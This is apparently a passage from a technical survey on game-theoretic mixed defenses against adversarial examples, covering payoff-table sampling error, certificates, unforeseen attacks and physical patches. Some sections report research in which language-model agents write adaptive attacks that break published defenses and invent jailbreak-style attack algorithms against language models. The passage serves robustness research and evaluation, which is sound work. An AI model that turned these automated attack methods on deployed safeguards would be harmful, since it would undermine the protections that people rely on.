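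### From "the algorithm stopped" to "the defense is safe"

A defender who says that his mixture will err on at most 50% of inputs because the run has stopped relies on five premises:

1. The solver found an equilibrium of the restricted game.
2. The payoff table was estimated on enough data.
3. The attacker's oracle is near-optimal.
4. The test images resemble the images that the classifier will meet in use.
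5. The attacker's gain is the defender's loss.

Solving the restricted game is the easiest step to get right. Some runs use approximate solvers, or stop when the value of the restricted game stops changing, which can happen far from equilibrium. But anyone with the table can check the solution in seconds by finding the best attack against p and the best classifier against q. If the two error rates agree, the solution is exact for that table. An error here doesn't invalidate the safety claim, because the inequality with the shortfall holds for any p.

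The evidence above counts against relying on a near-optimal attacker, though a real attacker has no exact oracle either. Timbers and colleagues note that in chess, an agent that loses only to one clever line of play and an agent that always resigns are equally exploitable, even though the first is stronger. It is therefore useful to know how much training it takes to find an exploit. But this supports only a claim about the computation an attack needs, such as "an attacker needs more than a thousand gradient steps per image", and the defender has to keep revising that claim as attacks improve. For example, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than published for nearly every defense that Croce and Hein retested.

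### Sampling error in the payoff table

Suppose a classifier errs on 500 of 1,000 attacked test images. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval for its true error rate runs from about 46.9% to 53.1%. That uncertainty is tolerable for one entry in the payoff table, but a ten-round run has 121 entries, and on average about six of their intervals will miss the true rate.

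Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, treat this as a multiple comparisons problem, meaning that many estimates can each be reliable while the whole set is not. One remedy they use is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error among all the entries. The intervals below all hold at once with 95% confidence, by the usual normal approximation and for error rates near 50%:

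| | 1 entry | 121 entries | 10,201 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images | ±3.1 points | ±5.6 points | ±7.2 points |
| 10,000 images | ±1.0 points | ±1.8 points | ±2.3 points |

Areyan Viqueria and colleagues prove that if every estimated payoff is within η of the truth, an exact equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2η-equilibrium of the true one. In a zero-sum game the defender has a tighter guarantee. The true error rate of the defender's mixture under any listed attack is at most η above the value computed from the table, because averaging entries cannot increase the largest estimation error among them. With 1,000 images and 121 entries, a computed value of 50% means the true error rate is at most 55.6% under any listed attack.

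Choosing the best of many estimates adds a bias. Suppose a defender compares 100 classifiers that all have a true error rate of 50%, each on its own sample of 1,000 images. The lowest measured rate will be about 46% on average, so the winner looks four points better than it is. With 11 classifiers the bias is 2.5 points. The bias is smaller if all the classifiers are tested on the same images, because their sampling errors are then partly correlated. A linear program also chooses among estimates in this way, so it is subject to the same kind of bias.

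Choosing the highest of many entries on the attacker's side pushes the estimate up, which makes it more cautious. This is also less of a mistake than it seems, because the threat model lets the attacker pick a separate copy of every image, and adversarial risk is defined by the most damaging copy of each test image.

The defender can remove this bias with little extra computation by scoring the final mixture once on images that played no part in choosing it, which leaves only the single-entry interval. The capture-the-flag experiments similarly average 20 simulated games per table entry during the run and 100 for every option that appears in the final equilibrium. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues also save samples by no longer refining entries whose estimates are already accurate enough.

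Scoring a best response on the same examples that produced it is riskier. *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (2026) bounds the resulting error for m samples by

$$\mathrm{rad}_m(\mathcal F)+O\!\left(L\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{m}}\right)$$

Here L limits how fast the payoff can change, and the first term, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the possible payoff functions can fit random noise on m examples. Large networks can fit random noise well, so the bound is of little use for them. The theorem also needs a payoff without jumps, so it does not apply to the error rate. For trained networks, the practical alternative is to test on held-out images.

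### Test images and images in use

A payoff table describes performance on the images in the test set. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about certificates, points out that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lack diversity and carry geographic and cultural biases, so results on them may not transfer. The problem is worse if the attacker influences which cases come up. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) notes that an equilibrium computed for one fixed distribution of cases gives no performance guarantee if the opponent can see the type of case or shift the distribution. An attacker with a list of photographs can choose to submit only those he knows how to alter. If, for half of the test images, one altered copy fools every member of a mixture, an attacker who submits only those images always succeeds, although the adversarial risk over the whole test set is 50%.

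The defender can still bound the error rate if the shift from the test set is limited. If no kind of image is more than k times as common in use as in the test set, the error rate in use is at most k times the adversarial risk. With a risk of 5% and k = 2, the error rate is at most 10%. At the risks around 50% that are typical of CIFAR-10 mixtures, the same k gives a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. Such a defender needs test images from the place of use, or a game in which the attacker chooses the image as well as the perturbation.

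### Attackers with other goals

The defender's guarantee does not depend on the attacker's motives. Timbers and colleagues state the standard result that an optimal strategy in a zero-sum game secures at least the game value against every opponent. The guarantee therefore holds even against real attackers who don't fit a zero-sum game because they want one particular wrong answer, pay for each attempt, or are absent most of the time. An attacker who pursues something other than the error rate can raise it no more than one who tries to maximize it.

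The guarantee can be expensive when attacks are rare. In the three-point example, the equilibrium defense answers "blue" everywhere and errs on half the inputs, attacked or not. The even mixture of classifiers A and B errs on a quarter of unaltered inputs and on three quarters under the worst attack. If the attacker reaches fewer than half of the inputs, the mixture has the lower average error, though its worst case is higher. (This comparison is a new calculation.)

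An equilibrium guarantee on the error rate is not enough if some errors harm the defender more than others. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign matters more than confusing two speed limits, but the error rate counts both mistakes equally. The defender then has to solve the game again with errors weighted by the harm they cause.

### Verifying an ensemble exactly

A proof could replace the assumption about the attacker's oracle. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) ask whether a randomized attack can force an error rate of at least α on every classifier in a given set. The attacker commits to a probability distribution over attacks, and the defender then picks the classifier that does best against it. They call the set robust if no such attack exists.

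For a fixed set of images, the minimax theorem implies that the highest error rate a randomized attack can force on every classifier equals the lowest adversarial risk of any mixture of those classifiers. A proof that no randomized attack can force an error rate of α on every classifier therefore also shows that some mixture has an adversarial risk below α, though it doesn't give the mixture's probabilities.

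Gross and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. They also prove that with N images and n classifiers the attacker never needs more than

$$(N+1)^n$$

different attacks. An attack matters only through the number of errors that it causes on each classifier, which is between 0 and N, so the attacker can merge any two attacks with the same counts. Four images and three classifiers give a limit of 125. Linear programming gives a much smaller one of three, because an optimal mixture needs no more attacks than there are classifiers.

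They then translate the question into constraints for an exact solver. The unknowns are the altered pixels, the probability of each attack, and yes-or-no variables that record whether each classifier errs on each image under each attack. One version uses Z3, a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, and the other uses Gurobi, a solver for linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. When the set was robust, Z3 never finished within two hours, while Gurobi proved robustness in 4 to 120 seconds.

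The problems were tiny, each with two or three binary classifiers, networks of up to about six layers, and two to four images of 6×6 to 10×10 pixels. Every "robust" verdict used α = 90% or 100%, so it rules out only an attacker who makes every classifier fail almost always. These verdicts also limited the sum of all pixel changes to at most 0.3. By comparison, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 per pixel allows a total change of 1.1 on a 36-pixel image.

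One of the verdicts, for three classifiers, four images and α = 90%, is also incomplete because the solver could use only two attacks. Suppose there are three attacks, each of which fools every classifier on every image, except that it leaves one classifier right on one image, a different classifier for each attack. Mixing all three equally forces an error rate of 11/12, about 92%, on every classifier, but no mixture of two guarantees more than 87.5%, so a solver restricted to two attacks would miss the three-attack mixture. The problem doesn't arise for α = 100%, since every attack in a mixture that always succeeds must itself always succeed.

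In these experiments, Gross and colleagues also tested a common shortcut, which is to compute an optimal attack on each classifier alone and try it on the whole set. The best of these attacks forced an error rate of 25% to 75% on every classifier, and an even mixture of them forced 33%. The solver working on the whole set reached 100% in all 19 comparisons, with generous budgets.

### Checking members in pairs

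In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) verify networks in pairs because verifying a whole ensemble gets exponentially harder as members are added. They give both networks the same input and use an exact verifier to check whether any permitted change to it makes both wrong. To pick an ensemble of five from ten trained networks, they ran these checks around 200 images that all ten classified correctly, then replaced members that often failed together with others. They used averaged ensembles and images of digits and clothing.

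Pair checks give a provable bound on the adversarial risk of a mixed defense, although Amir and colleagues do not use them this way. For an averaged ensemble they are only a guide, because one very confident wrong member can outweigh the rest. For an even mixture of two members, checking each network and the pair determines every case in the earlier formula ½(η₁ + η₂ − q), which gives the exact adversarial risk on the images checked. With more members, an altered image that fools a group also fools every pair in it. The chance of error on an image is therefore at most the largest total probability of any group in which every pair can fail together. If five equally likely members are all vulnerable but no two can fail together, the risk on that image is at most 20%. Checking five members takes 15 queries per image, five for single networks and ten for pairs.

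### What a smoothing certificate covers

Attacks give only a lower bound on adversarial risk because, as *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) notes, one technique's failure to find an adversarial example does not mean another would fail. Certificates give an upper bound, and the shortfall δ is at most the difference between the two bounds. If an attack causes errors on 50% of the images and certificates leave 70% unprotected, δ is at most 20 percentage points.

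Randomized smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image, scales to larger networks than exact verification because it needs only the network's answers. Cullen and colleagues give the certified radius as

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, p_B is an upper limit on the share of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No change with a Euclidean length below r can alter the smoothed answer. The shares come from samples, so the certificate holds with a chosen high probability.

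With σ = 0.25, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the radius is 0.32. An attacker who may change every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 can move the image a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, far outside that radius. Cullen and colleagues give the general conversion, in which a Euclidean radius r in d dimensions covers changes of at most r/√d per value, or about 1.5/255 here. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* covers a different kind of change, where attackers may alter a limited number of input values by any amount.

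The certificate applies to a fixed vote. So does its extension to ensembles in *CEAR* (2026), which smooths each network and certifies the ensemble's answer if that answer's probability is reliably above one half. A defender who draws one network per image can still use certificates for the individual networks. A network certified to be correct for every attack within the budget cannot contribute an error, so the mixture's risk on an image is at most the total probability of the networks without such a certificate. If three of five equally likely networks are certified this way, the risk on that image is at most 40%.

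### Certified robustness and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, but does not show whether the current answer is right. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same class with a constant probability of 0.75 certifies everything and is useless. An input that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for its wrong answer, so a user cannot tell from the certificate whether an attack has taken place. They add that an attacker who sees the certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be and can search elsewhere, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Rotations and shifts of the image also usually fall outside the certified set.

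The paper considers the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none, and answers that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protection. It offers no study of users of certified classifiers to support this prediction.

The argument is weaker when certificates are used to check a double-oracle run. Researchers know the true labels of their test images, so they can count an image as safe only if the answer is both certified and correct. The resulting figure is a valid upper bound on adversarial risk for those images. In deployment, where the true labels are unknown, the argument applies in full.

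### How to tighten the bound

The improvement that takes the least computation reuses attacks that the run has already stored. For each image, the evaluator can use the predictions that filled the table to choose the stored copy that fools the largest share of the final mixture. Suppose one stored attack fools the whole mixture on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Each column of the table shows an error rate of 50%, while choosing per image gives 100%. Because the threat model allows a different attack for each image, the result is a valid lower bound on adversarial risk, and it is at least as high as the error rate in the best single column.

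New attacks help most if they fail for different reasons, as the poker results suggest. Against a mixture, an evaluator could combine expected-loss PGD, ARC and attacks on single members, then keep the most damaging copy of each image. If the members are small enough to verify, the evaluator can also run exact pair verification on a few hundred images and count how many of the failures it finds are also found by the combined attack. This measures the attack's shortfall directly.

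Published results should also state how much computation the oracle used. Timbers and colleagues report that exploiters for games such as chess and Go needed 64 specialized processors to play and 4 to learn for a day. Their Go agent had beaten two established programs in every game, but the exploiter still learned to beat it by reaching positions whose final score the agent misjudged. The exploiter needed longer when the agent could search more per move. For a classifier, the equivalent is a curve of error rate against attack steps and restarts. If the curve rises, as it does for DONAS-AT on CIFAR-10 between 20 and 100 steps, the shorter attack underestimated the error rate. A flat curve is weaker evidence about whether the attack was strong enough, since the chess exploiter's results were also flat, with no wins.

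## Attacks that were not in the computation

Even a perfect attacker oracle searches only the changes that the threat model allows. Whether the defender's guarantee holds against a new attack depends on what is new about the attack.

### What can be new about an attack

An attacker may search better within the same threat model, as ARC did against boosted adversarial training. The guarantee covers such an attack in principle, because adversarial risk counts the worst permitted change regardless of which algorithm finds it. In practice, the defender doesn't know how far the oracle falls short of that worst case, and learns about the extra errors only when someone publishes the attack. GaME's guarantee doesn't cover such an attack even in principle, because its attacker can only choose from a list of named algorithms.

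The attacker may also make a kind of change that the threat model leaves out, such as a rotation, a patch, snow, or a change that is small in a different norm. The guarantee then holds only for altered images that happen to stay within the original budget. For example, it covers a photograph brightened by 5/255 in every colour value if the budget is 8/255. A ten-degree rotation usually exceeds that budget, so a mixture with an adversarial risk of 45% under the original threat model might fail on every rotated image.

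The guarantee does not depend on the attacker's motives, so it still holds if the attacker pursues a new goal through wrong answers. A new goal matters when the attacker wants something that the payoff doesn't count as a loss. For example, GaME counts a refusal to classify an attacked image as a success for the defender. An attacker who wants to disable the system could cause a refusal every time, and the defense would still have a perfect score.

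The attacker's only move in the game is to alter each input once, before the defender draws a network. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who alters the training data, learns which network was drawn, or submits many versions of the same image.

### A third attack, worked by hand

Suppose a run ends with two defenses and two attacks, and someone then invents a third attack. The robust accuracies, made up for illustration, are:

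| | Attack one | Attack two | Attack three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense 1 | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Defense 2 | 70% | 30% | 20% |
| Even mixture | 50% | 50% | 15% |

Before the third attack is added, the even mixture is the equilibrium defense and guarantees 50% accuracy. If the oracles can return only these two defenses and two attacks, the computed exploitability is also zero. The third attack cuts the mixture's accuracy to 15%. The defender could not have predicted this from the first two columns, which are compatible with any third column.

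The defender can add the third attack to the table and solve the game again. If defense 1 has probability p, the mixture's accuracy under the third attack is 20 − 10p percent, which is highest at p = 0. The defender should therefore always play defense 2, which guarantees 20%. A mixture's accuracy under any one attack is a weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it cannot exceed the best of them.

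To recover more accuracy, the defender must add a new network. Suppose the defender trains a third network that keeps 40% accuracy under each of the old attacks and 70% under the new one. At equilibrium, the defender plays each of the two old defenses with probability 3/13 and the new one with probability 7/13, which guarantees 44.6% accuracy against all three attacks. The old defenses still help, since the new network alone guarantees only 40%.

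### Adversarial training and unforeseen attacks

Real networks lose a great deal of accuracy under attacks left out of their training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them against eight attacks. Besides perturbations bounded in the familiar norms, the attacks include warping the image, perturbing its compressed JPEG form, and adding fog, snow or a noise texture. The attacker uses gradients to optimize the fog or snowflakes, but randomly placed snow of the same kind has little effect on the networks.

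Their score compares a network with one trained directly against the attack in question, so 100 means that the two are equally accurate under that attack. The networks trained on max-norm attacks scored as follows, with budgets in steps of 1/255:

| Training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against max-norm attacks | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
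| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some adversarial training helps against attacks that were not used in training. Above a budget of about 8, though, further increases raise or maintain the score against max-norm attacks but lower it against the others. Networks trained on Euclidean attacks did better on the other six, with a best average of 50.7.

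Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) later rewrote the paper under the same title, with nineteen attacks on the full ImageNet and a rule that defenders may not train on the attacks used for testing. Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that alters an image x according to settings δ. In the "wood" attack, for example, δ controls a pattern of concentric rings laid over the image. The attacker runs PGD on δ instead of on the pixels and keeps δ within a budget. The benchmark's main measure is the average accuracy under eight of these attacks. The last column below, newly calculated from the published results, gives the accuracy under whichever of the eight lowers it most.

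| Network | Unaltered images | Max-norm attack, 4/255 | Average of eight unforeseen attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, max-norm training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, Euclidean training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| Vision transformer, max-norm training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
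| DINOv2, a large pretrained transformer | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

The ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 keeps 38.9% accuracy against the kind of attack it trained on, though the test used a weaker version than training did. Its average accuracy against the unforeseen attacks is a quarter of that. DINOv2 has the best average against the unforeseen attacks despite its low accuracy under the max-norm attack, so robustness in one threat model is a poor predictor of robustness in another.

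Average accuracy over attacks overstates a network's robustness to an opponent who can choose among them. An attacker who knows the network would always pick the most damaging of the eight, which leaves the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 with 0.7% accuracy. Choosing the attack separately for each image would lower the accuracy further.

### Training against several norms at once

An obvious remedy is to train against more than one kind of attack. Within the family of norms this works better than one might expect, because robustness in two norms can imply robustness in a third. A linear classifier shows why. Let its score be w·x + b and let m be the size of the score on the original image. A change of at most ε∞ in every colour value moves the score by at most ε∞‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes. A change whose total over all values is at most ε₁ moves it by at most ε₁‖w‖∞, where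 ‖w‖∞ is the size of the largest weight. If neither can flip the answer, then

$$\|w\|_2^2\;\le\;\|w\|_1\,\|w\|_\infty\;\le\;\frac{m^2}{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}$$

so no change with a Euclidean length below √(ε₁ε∞) can flip it either. With ε∞ = 8/255 and ε₁ = 12, this protects against Euclidean changes up to 0.61 on a CIFAR-10 image. The max-norm budget alone would protect only up to 0.03, and the budget on the total change only up to 0.22.

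*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) credits Croce and Hein with two related results for neural networks. One derives a certificate for every norm of this type from certificates for the max norm and the total change. The other makes a network robust to attacks in all of these norms at once by fine-tuning it with attacks in just those two.

These results depend on the geometry of norms and give no protection against snow or rotations. Kang and colleagues trained on several attacks together and concluded that this does not easily improve on max-norm training against unforeseen attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues note that most work on robustness to several attacks combines only norm-bounded attacks and does not require the test attacks to differ from the training ones.

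### The record of broken defenses

Attackers have long succeeded by searching better within an unchanged threat model. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and two co-authors broke thirteen published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, all thirteen came from leading conferences, and most had already been tested against an adaptive attack in their original papers. Tramèr and his co-authors succeeded by tailoring their attacks to each defense, which suggests that the earlier attacks were not adapted enough.

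*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers no longer treat breaking one defense as a publishable result, and attack papers typically break eight to thirteen at once. This record shows that a defense can pass its designers' own tests and still fail against a later team's attacks. It does not show what share of all defenses fail, because attackers choose their targets and rarely publish failed attempts.

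One defense in GaME attacks the incoming image with one network and classifies the result with another. An earlier attack that averages over random choices had succeeded against this defense at most 20% of the time. GaME's new attack, which adds momentum to that averaging, cut the accuracy of the defense's original version from 76.6% to 26.2%.

The same pattern appears in defenses for language models, where the attacker changes text instead of pixels. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of the 12 such defenses it tested, although the papers that introduced them had reported rates near zero.

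### AI agents that write the attacks

Writing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, which has limited how thoroughly anyone tests a new defense. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether a language model can do this work. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 that describe distinct defenses and link to code. They got only 46 of these running, which gave 51 implementations, and added 24 simpler ones written as teaching exercises. The model receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and returns altered images. It breaks a defense if the defense's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

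The agent first gets the defense to run on an image, then makes the whole computation differentiable, then tries a single gradient step, and finally runs a full iterative attack. The best agent in the first version of the paper completed these four steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research implementations, respectively, so most failures occurred before the attack began. Some failures came from randomized defenses, where the agent had a working copy of the defense but rejected it because the outputs did not match exactly. The same could happen with a mixed defense.

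The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports a higher success rate. An ensemble of agents broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research implementations. Carlini and colleagues caution that a success is not a definitive break, since they may have used simplified versions of some defenses or poor settings. Some of the defenses also had published breaks that a model could have seen in training, although placing the attack paper in the model's context did not help much. Coding agents have improved considerably since 2025, so these results probably understate what an agent can do now.

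*Claudini* (2026) uses agents to invent attack algorithms for language models. The agents add each new algorithm to a library they can build on, and the best ones beat more than thirty existing methods. The researchers argue that defenses should be tested against at least this kind of automated search.

These results suggest a better attacker's oracle for double oracle. In each round, an agent could inspect the current mixture and write an attack for it, and the run would keep whichever of that attack, PGD and ARC does the most damage. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. At those prices, ten rounds with one attempt each would cost at most about $37, excluding GPU time. The real cost would be higher because a mixture of ten networks is probably harder to attack than one defense, but it would still be small next to the cost of training.

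An agent that rewrites its attack after each failure would also be harder for the defender's training to exploit than a fixed attack, but it still does not bound the shortfall. With a fixed perturbation budget, it stays inside the threat model, so it cannot reveal the defender's weaknesses to rotations or snow unless someone widens the task.

### Preparing for attacks that nobody has listed

Diversity measured against known attacks need not carry over to unknown ones, so making the population diverse does not ensure that some member will withstand a new attack. In the example with three attacks, defenses 1 and 2 look ideally diverse on the first two because each is strong exactly where the other is weak, but both fail on the third.

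Dbouk and Shanbhag report that stronger adaptive attacks also broke three early methods for building diverse ensembles within a single threat model. One method pushes the members' gradients in different directions, another makes the members disagree about the wrong classes, and the third stores the members' numbers at very low precision.

The networks that Kaufmann and colleagues tested have different weaknesses. DINOv2 keeps 46.2% accuracy under an attack that overlays coloured polygons and 14.3% under the JPEG attack, while the max-norm-trained vision transformer keeps 8.1% and 52.6%. In a new calculation from these results, a defender who draws DINOv2 with probability 0.835 and the other transformer otherwise keeps 16.3% under the worst of the eight attacks, compared with 14.2% for DINOv2 alone. The calculation assumes the attacker knows which network the defender drew, because the published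 figures come from attacking each network directly.

This defender could not get above 17.2% even with all ten networks in the main results to choose from, because none of them does better than that against an attack that makes the image look low-resolution. As in the worked example, doing better requires adding a new network.

A second reply is to add each attack when it appears. Double oracle suits this well, since a new attack is another column in the payoff matrix. The GaME paper also lists the ease of adding attacks as an advantage of its framework. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* takes this approach with a single network, which starts from adversarial training and adapts as new threat models appear. It points out that earlier work on several attacks assumed that the defender knows all of them in advance. Keeping a list of networks preserves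 the old members' resistance to old attacks, which a continually updated network can lose.

The drawback is delay. In the worked example, solving the game again takes seconds but recovers only 5 of the 35 points lost, and recovering the rest requires a training run. Until then, the attacker has the advantage. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of online advertisers who alter pixels to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The defender also can't add attacks they haven't noticed, and a successful evasion may leave no trace.

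The third reply is to put whole families of attacks into the threat model from the start. The attacker may then choose any altered copy from any family, and the guarantee covers all of them together:

$$S(x)=\bigcup_{A} S_A(x)$$

S_A(x) is the set of copies of image x that family A can produce. The attacks by Kaufmann and colleagues fit into double oracle directly, because each runs PGD on a bounded list of settings. The attacker's oracle would run every family against the mixture and keep the most damaging copy of each image.

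The computation grows with the number of attack families. Ordinary adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes 11 passes over the data per epoch, counting the weight update, and training against eight families would take 81, about seven times as many. Some families may take more steps to optimize than others. The mixture that is best against all families may also do worse than the old mixture against max-norm attacks.

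No list of attack families is complete. Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one that the defense designer does not know and that a person would judge to leave the true label unchanged. A game could in principle allow every change that leaves the label unchanged, but nobody can write that set down as a constraint. No attack algorithm can therefore search all of it, and the result would have no guarantee even if the run appeared to converge.

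### Withholding a whole family of attacks

A defender can still estimate how much a new attack would hurt by leaving a known one out of the computation and then testing against it. The abstract of *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* presents the paper's new attacks as a way to verify robustness against "unforeseen attacks". But in the main experiment, the researchers generated 1,000 altered images with each attack, used 800 to fill the payoff table, and tested the resulting mixture on the other 200, so the test included new images but no new attacks. The accuracy predicted from the table differed from the measured accuracy by 1.73 points on average, which is good evidence that sampling error was small but reveals little about unforeseen attacks.

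Another experiment in the paper shows how much leaving out one attack can change a defense's measured accuracy. The defense consists of two networks and refuses to answer when they disagree. MAGE, the attack on several defenses at once, pushes each network away from the right answer, but they often end up with different wrong answers, so the defense refuses. A modified version pushes both networks towards the same wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the defense's accuracy, counting refusals as successes, was 60.4% under the original attack and 10.4% under the modified one. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell from 85.3% to zero.

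The paper prints its payoff tables in full, which makes a rough withheld-family test possible. The following is a new calculation from the Tiny ImageNet table, which has four defenses. Four of its attacks target one defense each, and twelve (six from MAGE and six from the modified version) target two at once. Solving the game with only the four single-defense attacks gives a mixture of three defenses with a predicted robust accuracy of 38.3%. The twelve withheld attacks are then added:

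| | Robust accuracy in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Predicted from the four single-defense attacks | 38.3% |
| Same mixture, with the withheld attacks added | 12.8% |
| Solved again with all sixteen attacks and the same defenses | 23.2% |

The most damaging of the withheld attacks targets two defenses that together have 75% of the probability. The table's samples are small, but standard errors of around three points per entry are far too small to explain a drop of 25 points. The three numbers follow the same pattern as the worked example, except that solving again recovers more. All sixteen attacks use the same pixel budget, so this test covers better search within one threat model, not new kinds of change. The four defenses also existed beforehand, whereas a double-oracle run would have trained new ones.

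A fair test for a double-oracle defense would go further:

1. Group the attacks by what they do to an image, such as small pixel changes, overlays, warps and compression effects. Two versions of PGD belong to the same family.
2. Withhold one family from everything that shapes the defense, including the attacker's oracle, the training data, the choice of probabilities and the decision when to stop. Kaufmann and colleagues offer a model for this, since they reserve eight attacks for testing and leave the other eleven for tuning.
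3. Run double oracle on the remaining families and freeze the mixture.
4. Attack the frozen mixture with the withheld family. The attack has to target the whole mixture, because weak attacks flatter mixtures most.
5. Repeat the run with the family included, and also test a single network trained with the same total computation.

The last step is necessary because attacks differ in strength. In the worked example, accuracy falls from 50% to 15%, but a run that had included the third attack and found the new network would have guaranteed only 44.6%. Omitting the attack therefore accounts for 29.6 points of the drop, and the harder game accounts for the other 5.4. Kang and colleagues make a similar correction when they divide a network's accuracy by that of a network trained on the attack.

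Testing eight attack families takes nine runs, one with all eight and eight that each leave one out. If a ten-round run takes about as much compute as four adversarial training runs, the whole test takes about as much as 36, and more if some families need longer attacks. A university laboratory could run this test on CIFAR-10.

None of the three experiments closest to double oracle on image classifiers tested the defender against attacks left out of the computation. The closest result comes from Cadet and colleagues' simulated fight over a computer resource, where defenders trained with PSRO did better against opponents left out of training than defenders trained by alternating best responses. Those opponents were scripted and did not adapt to the defender, so they were a much milder test than a white-box attacker using a new kind of attack.

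## Physical attacks, sensors and simulated military games

An attacker who alters an image file can fit the change to that image, but one who prints a patch or paints a vehicle has to choose the pattern before the encounter, without knowing the camera's angle or the lighting. The defender's detector may also be on a car, drone or robot arm that can move for another view.

### Committing before the encounter

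Let a be a pattern together with the place where the attacker puts it, v the viewing conditions, and x(a, v) the image that the camera then records. The attacker's best result against a classifier f is the left-hand side of

$$\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\ell(f,x(a,v),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\,\ell(f,x(a,v),y)\Big]$$

An attacker who paints a vehicle must use one pattern for every view, and can do no better than one who could choose a new pattern for each. Suppose one pattern hides the vehicle only from the front, another hides it only from the side, and the two views are equally likely. Each pattern then works half the time, while an attacker who could switch between them would always succeed. If a third pattern works 60% of the time from either view, it is the best of the three to paint.

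In another respect the physical attacker is stronger, because a patch can completely replace the pixels it covers. A guarantee for pixel changes of up to 8/255 does not apply to such patches, so the defender has to solve a new game in which the attacker chooses a pattern and where to place it.

### One patch against several robots

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, measured how well such a pattern carries over between defenders. Their targets are robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They tuned two versions of a 25-centimetre patch on one policy, FastWAM, and tested them unchanged on four others in simulated tasks, with 400 attempts per entry. The robots completed the following shares of their tasks:

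| Robot policy | No patch | Random pattern | Tuned patch 1 | Tuned patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used for tuning) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 26% |

A random pattern of the same size already lowers the robots' success rates by 7 to 33 points, so part of the damage does not come from tuning the pattern. The patch's position matters as much as its pattern. At three other spots on the table, the same patches left success rates between 50% and 91%.

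These results form a payoff table, although Liu and colleagues did not treat them as a game. The table also includes patches from four earlier methods, and a new calculation from it gives an equilibrium in pure strategies. The defender always uses OpenVLA-OFT, the attacker always uses the first tuned patch, and the robot succeeds 49.25% of the time. No other patch in the table does more damage to OpenVLA-OFT, and no other policy does better against that patch. Choosing a policy at random gains nothing, because one patch that transfers well works on all of them. But nobody tuned a patch on OpenVLA-OFT itself, so its row probably lacks the most damaging entry. A table with such patches for every policy might well have a mixed equilibrium.

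The team also printed the patches and reported that both disrupted a real robot. The main text gives no success rates for that test, so it does not show how much of the simulated effect remains when the patches are printed.

### A camera that takes another look

The defender can also move the camera. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the system takes an image, updates its internal summary of the scene, decides where to move the camera, and repeats this for up to 16 steps. Training rewards it for becoming more certain and more accurate.

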